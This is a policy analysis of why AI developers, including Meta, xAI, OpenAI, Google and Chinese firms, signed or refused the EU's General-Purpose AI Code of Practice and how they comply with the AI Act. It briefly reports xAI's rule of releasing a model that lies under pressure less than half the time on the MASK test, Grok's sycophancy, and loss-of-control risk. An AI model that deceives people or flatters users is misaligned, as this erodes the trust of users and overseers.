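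In any case, low cost explains only why a company would not mind signing. It still needed something to gain.

### Did the companies sign to protect their reputations?

Microsoft came closest to giving this reason when Linde wrote about building trust in its models. Anthropic's claim that it had "long championed" the Code's values served the same purpose, and OpenAI used its statement as much to promote its work in Europe as to explain a legal decision.

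The Commission had its own interest in making signatures valuable. In *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), an interview published three days after the Code, the MLex reporter Luca Bertuzzi said that the political mood in Brussels had turned against technology regulation. He said the Commission needed to show that the Act did not obstruct innovation, and that signatures from leading AI companies were the best way to do so. According to Bertuzzi, its message to developers was that signatories would be on "the good guys list" and the rest on a list of bad guys.

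Meta's refusal on 18 July probably sharpened this contrast. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced their decisions after it, and news coverage would have grouped any of them that refused with Meta. None of them gave this as a reason for signing, but companies rarely admit to such a motive.

The explanation that companies signed mainly for publicity fits Amazon and IBM badly, because they seem not to have publicized their signatures themselves and to have relied on the Commission's list instead.

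After signing the Code, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026. In this initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, they promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the pledge lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). These four companies are evidently willing to make public promises about safety. But a promise that no one can enforce commits them to little, whereas the Code brings reports, reviews and a regulator that checks them, so reputation alone seems a weak reason to sign it.

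### Did signing buy easier supervision?

The explanation with the best evidence is that the Commission offered signatories a grace period, though much of that evidence comes from one reporter. The Commission made the offer to developers in private meetings and at first denied it in public. Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, reported on 22 July that the Commission had confirmed the offer, and thought it might have helped to persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Unlike the pause that Mensch and others had requested, the grace period would let the duties begin on 2 August 2025, but the Commission would be lenient with signatories that needed time to carry out their commitments.

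Companies also faced an implied threat. In the interview with Jahangir, Bertuzzi said that refusing to sign would mean "putting a target on your back". The Commission could send a company that refused requests for information from September 2025, build a case and open a full investigation as soon as its powers began in August 2026. Bertuzzi doubted that the Commission would go that far, given how gently it had enforced its other digital laws. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines by 1 August, when the first list appeared.

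Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, also saw a strong incentive to sign in what it called a "presumption of conformity". That term overstates the legal position, but a company could reasonably value a regulator's goodwill even without a guarantee.

A day after the Code was published, the industry association CCIA Europe said that without further improvements, signatories would "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories" because of the Code's extra burdens. Two of its members, Google and Amazon, still signed within about three weeks. The association may have exaggerated to win concessions, or the Commission may have made signing more attractive by confirming the grace period in the meantime.

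The timing of the early commitments also suggests that Mistral and OpenAI cared more about their standing with the regulator than about the exact terms. When they announced their decisions, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on which models the rules cover, or the template for the public summary of training content. Bertuzzi wondered how many developers would commit before seeing the template, which could expose them to lawsuits from rights holders. However, both companies would have had to use the template whether or not they signed.

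Google's decision to sign all three chapters is perhaps the most revealing detail. The Commission had confirmed on 17 July that providers could leave out chapters, and copyright was the first of the three specific problems in Walker's statement two weeks later. Google could have signed the safety chapter and left out the copyright one, as xAI did, and still been on the Commission's list. Existing practice does not explain why it signed the copyright chapter anyway. The most likely reason is that Google did not want to have to prove its copyright compliance another way.

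No company has said that it signed in return for leniency, though Smith came closest when he welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement". Bertuzzi reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The companies were under pressure, but "forcing" is too strong, since Meta had the same offer and warnings as its competitors and still refused.

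## Why did Meta refuse?

Meta said it refused because the Code is legally unclear and asks for more than the AI Act does. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code. The post doesn't mention any specific measure in the Code, so both claims are hard to test. Kaplan had opposed the Code since at least February 2025, when it was still a draft, so the final wording may not have mattered much to the decision.

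### Kaplan's statement

Kaplan wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that Meta had reviewed the Code carefully and would not sign it. His two legal objections were that the Code introduces "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

The rest of the post was about Europe's economy. Kaplan wrote that European businesses and policymakers had spoken out against the regulation, and he cited the July letter asking for a delay. In the text TipRanks published, he said 44 companies were behind the letter, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP. He wrote that Meta shared their fear that "this over-reach" would "throttle" the development and use of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. The letter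 is weak support for refusing the Code because it predates the final text.

Kaplan had made a harsher version of the argument at a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025. He called the future Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of "Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*). Google also disliked the drafts, but it thought the final text was better and signed. Kaplan's July post does not mention any improvement or repeat the complaint about open-source models.

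Meta could also have signed only one or two of the code's three chapters. It may have found something unacceptable in all three, but given what Kaplan said in February, it seems more likely that Meta objected to signing at all.

### Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

Kaplan gave no examples, so the best place to look for them is among critics who agreed with him. Meta belongs to CCIA Europe, the trade association that thought the final copyright section had become worse. CCIA's senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, called the Code "a disproportionate burden on AI providers" in the association's *AI Act* (2025). Stieffatre reported that eight technology lobby groups had made the complaint about scope in January 2025, telling the Commission that the draft would add requirements "of a political or legislative nature" that the Act did not contain.

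These complaints are still general, so the table compares some of the Code's more demanding promises, and two that closely follow the Act, with the articles they implement. Hello Partner's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU AI Code of Practice in Shocking Statement* (2025) singles out the two copyright rules.

| What a signatory promises | Article | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| Respect rights holders' opt-outs | 53 | The same |
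| Keep pirated content out of training data | 53 | A policy for complying with copyright law, with no mention of piracy |
| Report serious incidents | 55 | The same |
| Write a Safety and Security Framework | 55 | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, with no mention of such a document |
| Give the AI Office a Model Report before release | 55 | Evaluating the model, with no mention of such a report |
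| Manage four named risks | 55 | Managing systemic risks, with no list of them |

Kaplan was right if he meant that the Code contains procedures the Act does not mention, such as the Framework and the Model Report. The table doesn't support his claim if he meant that the Code regulates matters outside the Act, because every promise listed there serves a duty the Act already imposes. The rule on piracy, for example, serves the duty in Article 53 to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The article doesn't mention pirated books, but it is hard to imagine a serious policy that ignores them.

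The code was also meant to add some detail to the Act. The Act itself provides for a code and set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for it, as the European Parliament's research service noted in a briefing (EPRS, 2025). Companies could not have learned how to comply with Articles 53 and 55 from a code that only repeated them.

The European Commission rejects the complaint, saying that the Code creates no new obligations and helps companies comply with the Act "without exceeding its scope or imposing additional burdens". The claim about burdens is the less convincing of the two, because a company might satisfy Article 55 with less paperwork than the safety chapter requires. However, that company would still have to do the work of explaining its method to the AI Office.

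Some critics thought the Code required too little. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) said the general message from European industry was that the Act and the Code went too far, but it also reported claims that the draft had watered down protections for fundamental rights. Those claims make "over-reach" look like one side's description of a compromise, though they don't prove Meta wrong about the safety chapter.

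### Does refusing reduce legal uncertainty?

Refusing to sign mostly increases legal uncertainty. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but it gave up the one method of compliance that the Commission had said it would accept in principle. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported that Meta would have to find its own way to comply, while the Commission would treat the Code as the benchmark. Meta would therefore have to guess how far it could depart from the Code. Kroet also expected non-signatories to face more inspections.

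The Commission removed some of the uncertainty in the Act on the day of Kaplan's post, when it published 36 pages of guidelines on who has to comply. According to PPC Land, a trade news site for marketers, the guidelines classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. These rules are useful to a company like Meta, whose models other firms adapt. But they clarify the Act, and Kaplan's complaint was that the Code had introduced new uncertainties.

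The code may have introduced a few legal uncertainties. For example, signatories to the safety chapter can't know whether the AI Office will find their criteria for acceptable risk strict enough. However, non-signatories have much the same problem, since Article 55 of the AI Act requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations without defining them.

Refusing does help in one narrower sense. A company can't be caught breaking promises it hasn't made, and the safety chapter has many detailed measures on which a regulator could fault a signatory. Meta may have preferred to argue about a few general sentences in the Act. That would be a reasonable choice for a company with a large legal department, but it is misleading to describe this preference for flexibility as "legal uncertainties".

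### Did Meta have other reasons?

Kaplan's post doesn't explain why Meta refused when Google, with similar worries, signed. Three other possible explanations are Meta's open-weight models, lawsuits over its training data, and its wider dispute with the EU.

Meta may have refused because it publishes its models' weights. Kaplan mentioned hurdles for open-source models in February. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't later withdraw the model or monitor how people use it, so the Code's requirements for monitoring after release are harder to meet. The Act's open-source exemption would not have solved this, because it excludes systemic-risk models, and the guidelines narrowed it further. PPC Land reported that a company loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if, for any purpose other than security, it collects personal data in exchange for access.

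But other developers of open-weight models signed the code, including Mistral, which has kept releasing them. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) mentions Mistral's Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that competes with Chinese open-weight models.

Meta's strategy has also changed. When it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the model mainly for its own products, whereas anyone could download the earlier Llama models (Fortune, 2026). In September it released Muse Spark 1.3, then its most capable model, without deciding whether to publish the weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. By October Meta also had Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it intends to keep closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the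 company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. If open weights had been the main obstacle, Meta could have reconsidered the Code at that point, but it did not, which makes this explanation weak for 2026, though it is still plausible for 2025.

There is less evidence that copyright lawsuits led Meta to refuse. Authors in the United States had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books, and the Code's Copyright chapter has a rule against pirated content. A lawyer defending such a case might well advise against signing a new promise on the same subject. But no statement or report seems to connect the lawsuits with the refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic were also facing copyright lawsuits over training data, and both signed the Copyright chapter. Meta could also have signed other parts of the Code without that chapter,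 as xAI did.

Meta's wider dispute with Brussels is the explanation that best fits the tone of Kaplan's post. The Commission had fined Meta about €798 million in November 2024 in a competition case about its Marketplace service, and €200 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. When Kaplan criticized the Code at an event in February, he also talked about replacing fact-checkers with user-written notes, a plan that EU institutions doubted would meet their requirements. Kitson also mentions the refusal in the context of continuing tensions between Meta and European regulators. Meta was already arguing that Europe regulates too much, so it had little reason to give the Commission a public success.

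This evidence is still circumstantial. Google and Microsoft have also had long disputes with the Commission, and they signed. Meta has also cooperated with the EU on some matters. On 10 July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the design of Instagram and Facebook was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. By the end of that month Meta had agreed to sign the content-marking code. In November it avoided a fine in a different case under the same act by promising to let users report illegal content in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta seems willing to make specific concessions in return for specific benefits.

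### Meta's models in the EU since the refusal

Meta has not changed its position. It was not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, and on 21 October Kitson still described it as having refused. There is no evidence that it has signed since then.

Meta's models have reached the EU even though it refused to sign the code. Its assistant, Meta AI, launched there in March 2025, before the refusal, as a chat function in six languages, according to Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025). The newer models belong to the Muse series.

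| Date | Model or product | Weights | Offered in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Yes |
| July 2026 | Muse Image | No sign of release | Yes |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Very likely |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch | Not established |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Not established |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Yes, through a Dutch hosting company |
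| December 2026 | Muse, an AI agent that runs on Muse Spark | Not applicable | Yes |

Meta says it placed Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, but AI Directory reported that the model at first powered Meta's app and website only in the United States, with other countries to follow. Meta also offered some partners a private preview, and it may have counted access by European partners as placing the model on the EU market. The evidence that Glimmer is on the EU market is that Meta has published an EU training summary for it, which Meta would be unlikely to do for a model it was keeping out of Europe.

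The agent is the most visible of these launches. Muse can carry out tasks across a user's accounts, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests using it to book a ski weekend in the French Alps. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it opened to adults across the EU on 7 December 2026, three months after its American launch and two weeks after its British one. European users have one setting for what Muse can read and another for whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026).

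Kaplan's prediction that the EU's over-reach would throttle frontier AI in Europe therefore looks exaggerated, at least for Meta's own products. EU rules may have contributed to the three-month wait for the agent, but Britain, which is outside the EU, waited almost as long. Meta may also have held back models that nobody outside the company knows about. The effect on European companies that build on frontier models is harder to judge, and Kaplan offered no evidence for it.

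### How does Meta say it complies?

Meta does not seem to have published a general account of its alternative adequate means of compliance. Its published accounts cover only the content it used for training and the risks of its most capable models.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark follows the Commission's template, which includes a question about whether the provider has signed the Code. Meta answered "No" there and in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image. Both documents name Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider.

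According to the Muse Spark summary, Meta used public datasets, licensed material, content collected by web crawlers, AI-generated data and information from its own services, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram. But the summary is vague where a copyright holder would most want detail. Meta answers the template's questions about the crawlers' names and the main domains they visited by referring readers to a page for web developers, which it may update "from time to time". It refers to the same page when answering what it did to respect opt-outs from text and data mining, and which opt-out protocols it honours. Meta names no protocol, although it writes elsewhere in the summary that its crawlers are designed to respect "standard web protocols".

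Meta dates the model's arrival on the EU market to April 2026 but writes that it collected training data up to June. The summary is a second version, so Meta probably revised it to cover a later update of the model. Researchers at AIAL could not find the first version. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because much of the information is on other pages. AIAL gave the same grades to several Claude models from Anthropic, which signed the Code, so Meta's grades can't simply be the result of refusing it.

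Meta has also published a safety report on Muse Spark. According to PulseAugur, a site that uses AI to summarise research, the report covers catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and cybersecurity threats. Meta's first assessments found high chemical and biological risks. It then added several layers of safeguards and decided to release the model. Article 55 requires this kind of work for systemic-risk models, and signatories do similar work. Meta has not publicly explained how its work satisfies the article.

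Meta does not seem to have said whether Muse Spark is a systemic-risk model, but a rough calculation suggests that it probably is. Its training summary lists more than 10 trillion tokens (small units of data) each for text, for images and video together, and for audio, which makes at least 30 trillion in total. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If Meta trained the model on all of this data once, training would have passed the threshold of 10^25 operations with about 56 billion parameters in use. Meta's smaller Glimmer model, derived from Muse Spark, has 30 billion parameters. The estimate could be wrong if Meta used only part of the data or if the model uses few of its parameters at a time.

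The answer also affects Meta's open models. Kitson suggested that publishing the weights of Muse Spark Open fits well with the Act's exemption for open-source models, but Constantin pointed out that the most capable models are likely to fall outside it. The exemption may well help Meta with Glimmer, which it released under a standard open-source licence, but much less with a large model.

### Why did Meta sign the content-marking code?

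A year after refusing the Code, Meta agreed to sign the EU's other AI code, on marking AI-generated content. The European Commission lists Meta under Section 1, for companies that provide generative AI systems, but not under Section 2, for organisations that use them. It also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI only under Section 1.

In July 2026, Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, explained the decision to sign the transparency code in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). His main reason was that people need ways to recognise AI-generated media as it becomes more realistic. He presented the signature as a continuation of Meta's policy of labelling such content, announced in February 2024, and of its work with other companies on technical standards. He also warned that a "growing array of different labels"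 could overwhelm people and add "regulatory complexity" for companies.

As PPC Land (2026) pointed out, the two decisions are consistent because the codes implement different parts of the Act. The content-marking code requires no Model Report and no policy on training data. It requires signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio and video. Providers must also offer a tool for detecting their marked content, and large providers like Meta must offer it for free. Meta already had a research demo of such a tool for its images. The requirement to watermark AI-generated text of more than 200 tokens may have been a bigger change.

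Meta may also have signed the marking code because a recognised method would spare it from defending its own in many countries, though Reinisch did not mention this. PPC Land reported that companies using their own marking methods must justify them to the market surveillance authorities of different member states, each of which makes its own assessment. Under the Code of July 2025, Meta has to persuade only the AI Office.

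The signature weakens one of Kaplan's arguments. Meta has now accepted that following a voluntary EU code can be a sensible way to comply with the AI Act, even when the code includes technical details that are not in the Act. Meta's objection must therefore be to the requirements of the July 2025 Code, or to what signing it would have meant politically. Reinisch mentions neither that Code nor Meta's reasons for refusing it in his post.

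## Why did xAI sign only the safety chapter?

xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that the rest of the Code would harm innovation and its copyright rules went too far. It announced this in a post on X on 31 July 2025, a day before the Commission published the first list of signatories. The company has since changed its name twice and now calls itself SpaceXSI, but its signature seems to stand.

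### xAI's statement

In the post, quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI wrote that the AI Act and the Code "have a portion that promotes AI safety". It said their other parts contained requirements that were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach". xAI did not answer a reporter who asked whether it would sign the other two chapters. The next day the Commission confirmed that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter and would have to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other adequate means.

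xAI's statement explains its decision on copyright better than its decision on transparency. It does not name the Transparency chapter, which mostly organises information that the Act requires anyway. xAI also complained about the Act itself, which applies to the company whichever chapters it signs.

The safety chapter has ten commitments, while the transparency and copyright chapters, which xAI did not sign, have one each, so xAI was not simply avoiding work. It may have wanted an accepted way to show compliance where its legal duties were heaviest and least clear, but it did not give this as a reason.

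xAI's training data do not look unusual, so they probably don't explain why it signed only the safety chapter. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares the sources that providers report publicly under the Act. Meta, OpenAI and xAI all reported the same six kinds: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, crawled web pages, user data and AI-generated data. Even so, OpenAI signed the Copyright chapter.

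Meta had also complained of "over-reach" two weeks earlier, but about the Code as a whole. xAI applied the word only to copyright and signed the safety chapter, which has the most procedures that the Act does not mention. This weakens Meta's case a little, because xAI was just as hostile to parts of the Code but still accepted its most demanding chapter.

### What did xAI avoid by leaving out two chapters?

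xAI avoided some specific methods and a few extra promises, but none of the duties in Article 53. The table sets out the main promises in the two chapters.

| Chapter | What a signatory promises | What xAI avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | To document its models, for which the Code supplies a Model Documentation Form | The form, but not the duty to document |
| Copyright | To write a copyright policy and carry it out | Nothing |
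| Copyright | To use web crawlers that follow machine-readable opt-outs | A commitment to particular protocols, but not the duty to respect opt-outs |
| Copyright | To keep out websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as pirate sites | The explicit promise |
| Copyright | To limit infringing output and forbid infringing use | The explicit promise |
| Copyright | To name a contact for rights holders and accept their complaints | The contact and the complaints procedure |

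The Model Documentation Form is the least convincing reason for xAI not to sign the rest of the code. The European Commission describes the form as a user-friendly way to record what the Act requires. A provider that does not use it still has to document its models, so xAI gained little except the freedom to organize its documentation differently.

Every provider must also have a copyright policy. The copyright chapter encourages signatories to publish a summary of their policy but does not require it, so a company can keep its policy private whether or not it signs. The law firm Steptoe (2024) notes that the duty applies wherever a model was trained, including in the United States, as long as the provider offers it in the EU.

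xAI's objection has slightly more substance on opt-outs. Open Future (2026), a digital policy think tank, explains that signatories commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable protocols. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission was still consulting on those protocols in December 2025. A company that signed in July therefore could not know exactly which ones it would have to follow. But SCL also describes respect for opt-outs as an obligation under the Act itself, so xAI would find it hard to argue that not signing let it ignore a widely used protocol.

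The claim of over-reach is strongest for the last three promises in the table. According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories must take proportionate technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and an EU website will list the pirate sites. Another law firm, Bristows, notes that signatories must also let rights holders complain when a company breaks the Code. Article 53 does not mention any of this. But a policy for obeying copyright law would have to deal with piracy and infringing output in some way, so the complaints procedure is the only clear addition. Handling complaints is a small burden for a company of xAI's size and is unlikely to be "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

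### What has xAI published on transparency and copyright?

xAI does not seem to have published a separate copyright policy. The best evidence of its approach is the summary of training content that the Act requires from all providers. It published the first version for its Grok 4.5 model on 8 July 2026 and a fuller one on 12 August, ten days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

| Subject | July version | August version |
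|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Respects "opt-out signals"; the only example is X users who opt out | Adds that it respects instructions not to train on crawled web content |
| Pirate sites | No mention | Uses a US government list as "a signal" when deciding what to exclude |
| Websites crawled | Types of site only | Types of site, and X by name |
| AI-generated data | From its own models, "including Grok" | Names Grok 4.3 |

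xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the July version, was very weak on opt-outs. Its only example concerned users of a social network owned by the same group, which does not help a newspaper or a photographer with their own website. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the August version, covers the wider web but still does not specify which protocols the crawler follows.

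xAI rejected the Code's copyright chapter and called its provisions an over-reach, but its new answer on piracy describes a looser version of one of them as its own practice. The answer refers to websites "recognized as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright", which is almost the Code's own wording. However, xAI relies on the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets, whereas the Code refers to sites recognised by courts or public authorities in the EU and the European Economic Area, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) explains. xAI also treats the list as one consideration, so it may still use a listed site.

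In both versions, xAI answers "No" to a question about signing a Code "that includes commitments to respect reservations of rights". Those commitments are in the Copyright chapter, so the answer is consistent with xAI's signature on the safety chapter. Maynard, however, took it to mean that xAI had not signed any of the Code.

xAI's summaries are no worse than those of its main competitors. AIAL gives the Grok 4.5 summary a C for both transparency and usefulness, while the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+. xAI's summary for a voice model, published in July 2026, gets a C+ and a C. These grades measure how informative a summary is, not whether the practices it describes are lawful.

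According to Maynard, the July document was xAI's first EU summary. AIAL has no summary for Grok 4.3, although xAI lists that model as on the market. This is not necessarily a breach, because xAI may regard Grok 4.3 as an update of Grok 4. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, early enough that its summary is not due until August 2027.

xAI also publishes model cards. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* runs to about 40 pages and covers the model's abilities as well as faults such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is useful public information, but it does not show whether xAI has the documentation that Article 53 requires, which need not be public.

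### Did xAI's safety practice fit the chapter it signed?

xAI's safety practices fitted the chapter badly in the summer of 2025 and considerably better a year later, at least on paper. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft risk management framework and promised an update within three months, but the update took six. In July, about three weeks before it announced that it would sign, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, according to Nolan (2025) in Fortune.

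xAI (2025) published its finished *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August, three weeks after announcing that it would sign. The framework covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, concluded in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework would reduce risk very little.

Its clearest example was xAI's rule for judging whether a model was too likely to act against its developers' intentions. xAI would release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch also argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks in question, so a stricter limit would not have solved the problem. xAI planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

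xAI's framework was a poor start for a company that had just declared its support for AI safety. But it did not prove that xAI had broken a promise, because the Commission had given signatories time to implement the Code.

In December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced it with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, written to comply with a new Californian law. It kept the same two categories of risk. The Code's influence is much clearer in the next version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, a month before enforcement began. xAI (2026) cites the Safety and Security chapter and adopts its four compulsory risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI promises to assess its frontier models fully at least once a year, to release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and to continue monitoring after release. It also promises to document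 a security goal, including which attackers it wants to stop.

One of the three remaining gaps is harmful manipulation, the only one of the four risks listed in the framework without a section on how xAI addresses it. OpenAI also had little on manipulation, but it admitted this and explained why the risk is hard to test for.

The framework also refers to "risk tiers" without describing them. The weak MASK threshold is gone and the framework now contains no numerical limits, so an outsider cannot tell what result would stop a release. The version xAI gives the AI Office may be more specific.

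The third gap is in how xAI allocates responsibility for risk, and judging by the published text, it seems to be the largest. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory's framework must describe how the company allocates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. xAI mentions "risk owners" in its section on incidents, but its governance section is only a few sentences long and refers mainly to internal structures and legal reviews. OpenAI's framework has a separate chapter on allocating responsibility.

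These documents largely leave out Grok's most notorious failure. In early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Britain's online safety and data protection regulators both opened investigations, according to the lawyers Heywood and Znaty. Such images are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess under the Code, although signatories must also look for others. The episode is therefore better evidence of weak safeguards at xAI than of a breach of the Code. The June 2026 framework, written after the scandal, says that harm to fundamental rights can count as a systemic risk but does not discuss such images.

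### Does xAI's signature still stand?

xAI's signature of the safety chapter appears to stand, under the company's old name. The Commission's list of 9 September 2026, the latest evidence, still named xAI as a signatory, and there is no sign that the company has withdrawn.

The doubt comes from a year of corporate changes. xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). In May, Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI (China Daily, 2026). In October, he said he would rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). By 20 November, the company was using the new name on its legal pages.

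The training summaries suggest that xAI survived as a legal entity under a new name. The July version names the provider as xAI LLC. The August version names SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC", with the same address in Palo Alto and the same representative in Estonia. xAI's signature might have lapsed if the company had been dissolved, but a company that changes its name normally keeps its commitments.

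This reasoning depends on xAI LLC having signed the Code. It probably did, but this is not certain because the Commission does not publish the signature forms. It is also unclear whether the company changed its legal name again in October or only its brand. Neither change affects the duties under the Act, which apply to whichever company offers Grok in the EU under its own name.

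## Where do Chinese developers and other absent companies stand?

Chinese developers have never appeared on the list of signatories. TechInformed noted their absence from the first version in August 2025, and the European Commission's list of 9 September 2026 still had none. Unlike Meta, no Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused to sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that no rule prevents them from signing.

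A company may be absent from the list of signatories because it has publicly refused to sign, because it has kept quiet, or because it has no general-purpose model on the EU market and so has no duties to meet. Only a public refusal shows what the company thinks of the Code. Meta is the only large developer known to have refused outright. xAI signed one of the three chapters and rejected the other two. Most other large developers that are absent seem to have kept quiet, though this is harder to confirm than a refusal because a company may have explained itself somewhere that attracted little attention.

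### Which Chinese developers have models in the EU?

| Company | Evidence of models in the EU | Likely kind of absence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An app, and models to download | Silence |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software | Silence |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | European companies use it for some tasks | Silence |
| Zhipu (GLM) | European companies use it, and Mistral offers it to customers | Silence |
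| Baidu (Ernie) | Some models are free to download | Silence |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Licences for some models exclude the EU | Possibly no model on the market |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Unclear | Unclear |

The evidence on Alibaba and Moonshot comes from *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business website Huxiu that relies partly on Financial Times reporting. The Commission's guidelines count offering a model for public download as one way of placing it on the EU market, so a developer that does this without excluding Europe probably has duties there. Use in Europe does not by itself prove that a developer has placed a model on that market.

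Tencent released several of its open Hunyuan models in 2024 and 2025 under a licence that does not apply in the EU. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway becomes the model's provider in Tencent's place. Tencent is the best example among the seven of a company staying off the EU market, though the exclusion covers only some of its models and newer ones may have different terms.

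### How has DeepSeek dealt with European regulators?

DeepSeek once came close to claiming that it had no European business, in a dispute over data protection, not the AI Act. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and whether the company stored the data in China. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and was not subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It had removed its app from Italian app stores, but the authority found that Italians could still use the service through the website. On 30 January, the authority banned DeepSeek from processing their data.

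The same argument would be weak under the AI Act. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the company DeepSeek had made its AI freely available in Europe, both as a download and as an online app.

In May 2025, a week after an order from the Greek data protection authority, DeepSeek appointed the Viennese firm Prighter as its EU representative. But it did not comply with regulators in Germany. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) had asked it to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending personal data to China unlawfully, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, and the Commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

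In South Korea, DeepSeek behaved quite differently. It admitted that it had overlooked Korean law, withdrew its app voluntarily, let users keep their prompts out of training, and was back in the app stores after ten weeks. Christakis and Raj call this pattern "selective engagement". They attribute it to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, Korea's stricter rules on local representatives, and the probable value of the Korean market to DeepSeek. They also allow for the more innocent explanation that a start-up with reportedly fewer than 200 employees was facing regulators in many countries at once.

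The Korean case strongly suggests that DeepSeek will sometimes cooperate with a foreign regulator. It seems to do so when it would face consequences for refusing, and a voluntary code puts little pressure on it.

### Do they have EU representatives or contact with the AI Office?

The AI Act itself requires providers of general-purpose models from outside the EU to appoint a representative, as Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* explains. Article 54 exempts open-source models that do not pose systemic risk, so a Chinese developer without a representative is not necessarily breaking the law.

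DeepSeek appointed Prighter as its representative under the GDPR, but there is no evidence that the appointment extends to the AI Act. A representative would be especially useful because DeepSeek has no European establishment and serves users directly from China, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. It is unclear whether the other six companies have appointed representatives.

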